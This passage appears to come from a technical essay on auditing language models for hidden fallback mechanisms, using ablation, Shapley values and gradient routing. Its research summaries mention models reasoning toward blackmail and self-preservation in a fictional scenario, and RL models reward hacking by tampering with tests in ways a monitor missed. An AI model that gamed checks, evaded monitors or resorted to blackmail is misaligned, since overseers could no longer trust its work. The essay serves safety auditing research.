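Further training lets a model's weights adjust to the loss of components, which makes the model more like a living animal. Wang and Tu's experiments on translation models closely parallel gene deletion. The researchers could remove three or four seemingly unimportant components together without harm, but removing more did significant damage. They then trained a new model from scratch without seven of these components. It scored 27.60 on English-to-German translation, compared with 27.56 for the full model. A model could therefore learn to translate just as well without components that the original had come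 to depend on.

Recovery after a large loss can be incomplete. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models* (Jing, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing neurons that held a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters cut its score on competition mathematics from 61.4% to 2.2%. Further training, with the intact model as a guide, raised the score to 41.7%. With a better choice of neurons to remove, the score fell only to 25.7% and recovered to 48.5%.

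### Recovery during long reasoning

A model can also respond to a loss without any training, through what it writes. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can correct an earlier mistake without any change to its weights.

Most of the evidence comes from putting errors into a model's written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of nine models in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, an invented fact or random characters. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the model was small or the disturbance came early. Recovery could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help, because rewording the reasoning removed many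 of them and made the answers less accurate. But the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models' ability to find the answer was intact.

A model can recover from an error without writing a correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports written corrections after 27% of the errors its researchers inserted, and distinguishes these from cases in which the model silently bypassed the error and answered correctly. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On school mathematics problems, the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases.

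The models made their own reasoning errors and still answered correctly on at most 1.9% of problems. That figure understates how often they recovered from errors, because their reasoning was usually right. The smallest R1 model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of problems, and it still answered about one in nine of those correctly. Models also tend to make their own errors on problems they find hard, so part of the remaining gap may reflect the problems' difficulty.

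A model may also restate an idea after it is deleted. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reasoned their way to blackmail in a fictional scenario. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, let the model continue, and counted how many deletions it took before the idea stopped returning. After a single deletion, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers kept each idea out completely, planning sentences mattered much more than statements about self-preservation, which were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. Deleting a sentence once can therefore mislead in the same way as a single knockout.

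These experiments left the model itself undamaged. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues came closer to an ablation in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), where they steered models towards an irrelevant concept at every token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a question about probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better answer. Such restarts improved 3.8% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

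Reading the off-topic text was enough to cause a restart. When the researchers gave the model the same text without steering, it restarted more often, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The model could evidently detect the problem in its own text, but continued steering also impaired the correction. A model might partly recover in experiments that use steering to suppress test awareness too, though McKenzie and colleagues have not tested this.

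Lasting damage to the weights is harder to overcome. Jing and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters in the linear layers of a reasoning model. On school mathematics, its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points while its reasoning grew from 386 to 799 tokens. The researchers consider most of the extra text redundant, and a further result supports this. When they trained the damaged and intact models to reason more briefly, the damaged model's reasoning shrank to 277 tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the intact model. If the extra text had been compensating for the damage, cutting it should have lowered the damaged model's accuracy much more, unless the training also repaired some of the damage. On competition problems, removing the parameters lowered accuracy by 14 points, even though the reasoning grew longer there too.

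Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found that damaged models often reach the right answer and then fail to stop. They removed 60% of the weights in the linear layers of a seven-billion-parameter model. About 41% of its unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically in the first seventh of the text, but the model continued until it hit the length limit. Quadrupling the limit rescued at most three more attempts in any setting. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model whose weights were stored less precisely. The model reached the right intermediate result, then wrote "wait" and "but" repeatedly and never finished, which suggests that the expressions of doubt that help an intact model recover can keep a damaged one from finishing.

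Ablating particular heads can have similar effects. In examples from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), models repeated operations, mixed up quantities from different problems or never stated an answer after selected heads were ablated. A model can thus recover from a mistake through long reasoning, but much less reliably when the damage persists, because it has to correct itself using the same damaged weights. Ablation tests that score a single word will miss this recovery.

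### Does the biological vocabulary add anything?

A sceptic could argue that statistics and causal inference already cover all of this. Statisticians call a system non-identifiable when different internal settings produce the same behaviour, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) applies the term to neural networks. Causal inference separates direct effects from total ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the theory of actual causality, which deals with cases like Suzy and Billy's rocks, could help decide which component is responsible when one compensates for another.

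The sceptic is largely right about the theory. Calling the backup name movers "degenerate" explains nothing about them that a causal diagram could not, and using the same word for variation between networks has caused confusion. But an auditor who knows that a cause can be hidden still needs to know which experiments will find it, and geneticists and neuroscientists have had decades to learn which of their methods mislead.

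The double knockout is the best example so far. Gong and colleagues' version ranked GPT-2's backup heads above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ablating heads one at a time. This supports the analogy only modestly, because causal inference could have suggested the same design and the method worked much less well on other groups of heads.

Researchers could borrow other controls, such as injecting a morpholino into fish that already lack the target protein. The equivalent would be to apply an unlearning method to a model that never learned the material, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Any ability the model then lost would be a side effect of the method.

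## How can an audit test for a fallback?

To find a fallback, an auditor usually has to remove parts in combination, as the simplest case shows. Suppose a behaviour has two routes, A and B, each equal to 1 when intact and 0 when removed, and the strength of the behaviour is

score = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).

As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, removing either route alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

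The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, gives both routes some credit. To calculate it, we start with every part removed, restore the parts one at a time and note how much each one raises the score. We then average over every possible order. If we restore A first, A raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If we restore B first, B gets all the credit. Each route therefore has a Shapley value of ½, and the two values add up to the intact score. For n parts, the value of part i is

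φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of parts restored before i, and v(S) is the score with only the parts in S intact.

The Shapley value alone does not reveal a fallback. If a signal has to pass through A and then B, the behaviour needs both, so whichever part we restore second gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each part gets ½, the same as when A and B are separate routes and either is enough. We can distinguish the two cases by removing A alone, which changes nothing when B is a separate route and stops the behaviour when B depends on A.

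*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) also uses an interaction term. It takes the Shapley value of A and B treated as a single part, then subtracts each one's value when the other is missing. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for two separate routes and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the chain. As with pairs of genes, a negative result suggests one part can cover for the other.

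### Shapley values in brains and networks

Fakhar and Hilgetag tried this on a network of 19 neurons that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, yet removing it alone hardly affected the game score.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. One input excites it, and a connection from the neuron to itself inhibits it. When only the self-connection was cut, neuron 0 took over and the player froze. Cutting the input as well removed the excitation, so the player recovered without a fallback. Removing two parts together can therefore look harmless because the second loss cancels the effect of the first, which is the opposite of synthetic lethality.

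Neurologists can't choose their patients' injuries, and most combinations of injuries never occur. In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) used scans of 272 patients and divided the brain into 151 regions. They trained a program to predict whether a patient with any set of injuries would have weakness on the left side, and calculated Shapley values from its predictions. The program was right about 95% of the real patients, but only 30 of them had the weakness, so always predicting "no weakness" would have been right for 89%. An auditor doesn't need such predictions, because they can remove any combination of components from the model and run it.

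In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) tested Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. They ranked the 256 experts by their Shapley values on arithmetic, then removed some of them and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally gets about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Dixit and colleagues see the limited effect of removing the low-ranked experts as a possible sign of redundancy, but the result would be the same if the task barely used those experts.

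Neurons with low individual values can also have a large combined value. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where removing one string player changes little because the others cover, but the values of the whole string section can add up to a large total. If 50 neurons could each sustain a behaviour alone, each would have a value of only 0.02, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise.

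Lesion studies have also led to faster ways of estimating these values. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) introduced a sampling method that made the calculation practical for large image-recognition networks. But large models pose another problem. When parts are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given part returns. GPT-2 would probably fail the name task in most of those states, so a head's Shapley value would mostly reflect how a badly damaged model behaves.

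### The cost of searching

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. At one second per test, the pairs would take about three hours, the triples nearly six days and the sets of four more than six months. Testing only pairs would miss a behaviour with three separate routes. Searching all the pairs would also require a second round on fresh prompts, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 pairs by chance.

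An auditor can cover more pairs per test by removing 12 random heads at a time. Each test then covers 66 pairs, and about 470 tests give any particular pair a 95% chance of being removed together at least once. But removing the other ten heads may do enough damage to hide the effect of removing that pair.

An audit could also test only likely partners. One way to choose them is by how closely what one component writes matches what a later one reads, which Ahmad and colleagues used to predict responses. This covers only direct connections, so it would miss a partner that responds through a component in between. Choosing components with similar weights would miss partners as different as fasciclin I and the Abelson kinase. Choosing components that do similar things in the intact model misses any that take on the job only after another component is lost.

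Gradients are faster still, because a single calculation estimates the effect of a small change in every component. But in the two-route example, the gradient for A is 1 − B and the gradient for B is 1 − A, so both are zero in the intact model and neither route appears to matter. Removing A and recalculating raises B's gradient to 1, which reveals the backup. Doing this once for each head in GPT-2 takes 144 recalculations instead of 10,296 tests. This method still misses a backup that is stronger than it needs to be, because weakening it slightly makes no difference even after A is removed.

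Yavuz used both gradients and measured effects to choose groups of 12 neurons, and warns that this may miss neurons that matter only in combination. On questions about subjects such as films and landmarks, only 22 of 2,112 pairs within these groups had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. Changing several neurons together typically had about 80% of the summed effect, whereas backups would have produced more than the sum. But a neuron that does nothing until another fails would seldom have been chosen, so these results don't show that backups are rare.

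The auditor can also search for a second circuit while penalizing overlap with the first, as Chen and colleagues did. To find a fallback, the auditor should leave out that method's preference for circuits whose removal makes the model fail, or remove the first circuit and search what remains. The search may still return another sample of the same mechanism. Because it selects connections by training, it may also assemble a circuit that the model never uses. Running the search on a model that can't do the task would show how often it assembles such circuits.

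### A sequence of tests

Suppose an auditor suspects that a component, A, makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The following tests start with the cheapest.

1. Remove A by zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. If all three reduce refusals, A probably contributes to them on these prompts. If only zeroing does, the unusual value may be causing the damage. If none does, A may be unused or may have a fallback.
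2. Weaken A's signal in steps, and look at each prompt separately as well as the average. Components that respond steadily are candidates for a standing backup, while a sudden response suggests one that switches on. The steps also show whether the first test removed the signal or reversed it.
3. Remove A together with each candidate. If a pair does clearly more damage than the separate effects predict, one of the two may be able to cover for the other.
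4. Repeat the joint removals with random partners from the same layers that do similar damage alone. If they give the same result, the model may simply be breaking down. Unrelated tasks should also still work.
5. Repeat the tests on other kinds of request, other languages, long conversations and deliberate attempts to break the refusal, and report each kind separately. The conclusions apply only to the kinds tested.
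6. Check whether a candidate, B, is sufficient. With A and the other candidates removed, restore B and see whether refusals return. If they do, B can sustain the behaviour with the help of whatever else is still intact.
7. If a joint removal stopped the refusals, keep those parts removed and briefly train the model to refuse some kinds of request. If it also starts refusing other kinds, and does so much sooner than a comparable model that never learned to refuse, something probably survived the removal.

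In the two-route example, A and B are each sufficient and neither is necessary, so an auditor who tests only for necessity would dismiss both. A test of sufficiency can also mislead, as with Yavuz's question about *The Lion King* and others like it. Copying in the neurons' activations from the simpler question typically raised the score of the intermediate answer, such as Simba, by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's score by 3.7. This is weaker evidence that the neurons carried the intermediate answer than it appears, because copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, depending on the model. Much of the effect was therefore disruption. Comparing with random neurons could not have revealed this, because changing them never flipped an answer.

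Yavuz drew only one random group per question. Several groups would show how much the results vary by chance, which matters most when the difference between the suspected part and the controls is small.

### How to report that nothing was found

"We found no fallback" means little unless the auditor also reports what the search could have found. Suppose the auditor removes A on 300 dangerous requests and no refusal changes. The true rate of change on similar requests is then probably below 1%. If the auditor also removes A with each of the other 143 heads in turn and still sees no change, the limit for all 143 pairs at once is about 2.6%, because a harmful pair has more chances to escape notice by luck. A useful report might read:

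> Removing head A, either alone or with any one other head, changed no refusals on 300 dangerous requests of three kinds. We used only mean ablation. We would probably have detected a pair that affects more than about 3% of such requests. We did not test larger groups, MLP neurons or other kinds of request, and we did no retraining.

The auditor also needs to know how precise the measurements of continuous scores are. Yavuz repeated 30 measurements per question with the prompts batched differently, and the largest change in the right answer's lead was between 0.125 and 0.5, depending on the model. The experiment could easily have missed interactions smaller than these changes.

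If an ability did not return after retraining, the report should say how much retraining the auditor tried. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) retrained models of up to five billion parameters on 512 passages, about half a million tokens. They expect that much more training would give some of the ability even to a model that had never seen the relevant data. The same amount of retraining is also a weaker test for a larger model, because it is a smaller share of the model's original training data.

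The auditor can also check whether the tests miss fallbacks by training a known one into a copy of the model and running the tests on that copy. If they miss the planted fallback, finding none in the original model is very weak evidence that it has none.

### Training an ability into removable weights

Developers could make such audits easier by deciding in advance where a model stores an ability. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. They add or set aside some neurons, let selected training text adjust only those neurons in the chosen layers, and delete the neurons after training.

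Researchers tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons did slightly more damage to general text than to virology text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of general training and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two documents. Its prediction error remained 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text. The gap was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the neurons had also learned related knowledge that nobody had labelled.

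Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once some neurons specialise in a subject, they already help to predict unlabelled text about it, so training does less to teach the rest of the model the same thing. If absorption works well, a fallback elsewhere in the model should be less likely.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a capability a model still learns outside the weights meant to hold it. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, tried to confine Spanish to a few weights, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted those weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on an amount of Spanish equal to only 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

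They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. During part of the training they switched off the biology weights, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Relearning biology took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. After an ordinary unlearning method, it took only 50. This method took 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The model had only 254 million parameters, and biology made up almost 4% of its training text, probably far more than a dangerous subject would in practice.

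Roland and colleagues gave each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) its own removable module. This let one training run replace five separate runs on filtered data, with at most 10% more active parameters in the MLP layers. When the researchers labelled all the text, removing a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject. When they labelled only half, it worked much better. In that case, the model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

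The latest version, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), deals with behaviour instead of knowledge. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by cheating. A monitor could detect only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test of its answer with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised this, the model stopped doing it but learned to delete a rule from the test instead, which it did about 26% of the time. This resembles triggered compensation, and an auditor who relied on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

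Ward and colleagues then kept the reward unchanged and let the flagged attempts update only a removable set of neurons. Before they removed these neurons, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles. After the removal it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. When they added and removed the same neurons without routing the flagged attempts to them, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing caused most of the improvement.

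In a test on coding tasks, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples that included cheating, then told it to cheat. After they deleted the removable neurons, it did not cheat on any of 99 tasks, whereas the model without this training cheated on roughly 30%. The remaining weights must therefore have done more than fail to learn cheating. They may have learned to counteract the removable neurons during training and kept favouring honest solutions after the removal, but the researchers did not test this. The result comes from a single training run.

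This method often left models worse at the intended task than penalties did, partly because useful skills can end up in the neurons the researchers delete. It can also fail to remove cheating if what those neurons learn from the flagged examples doesn't generalize to the kinds of cheating the monitor misses.
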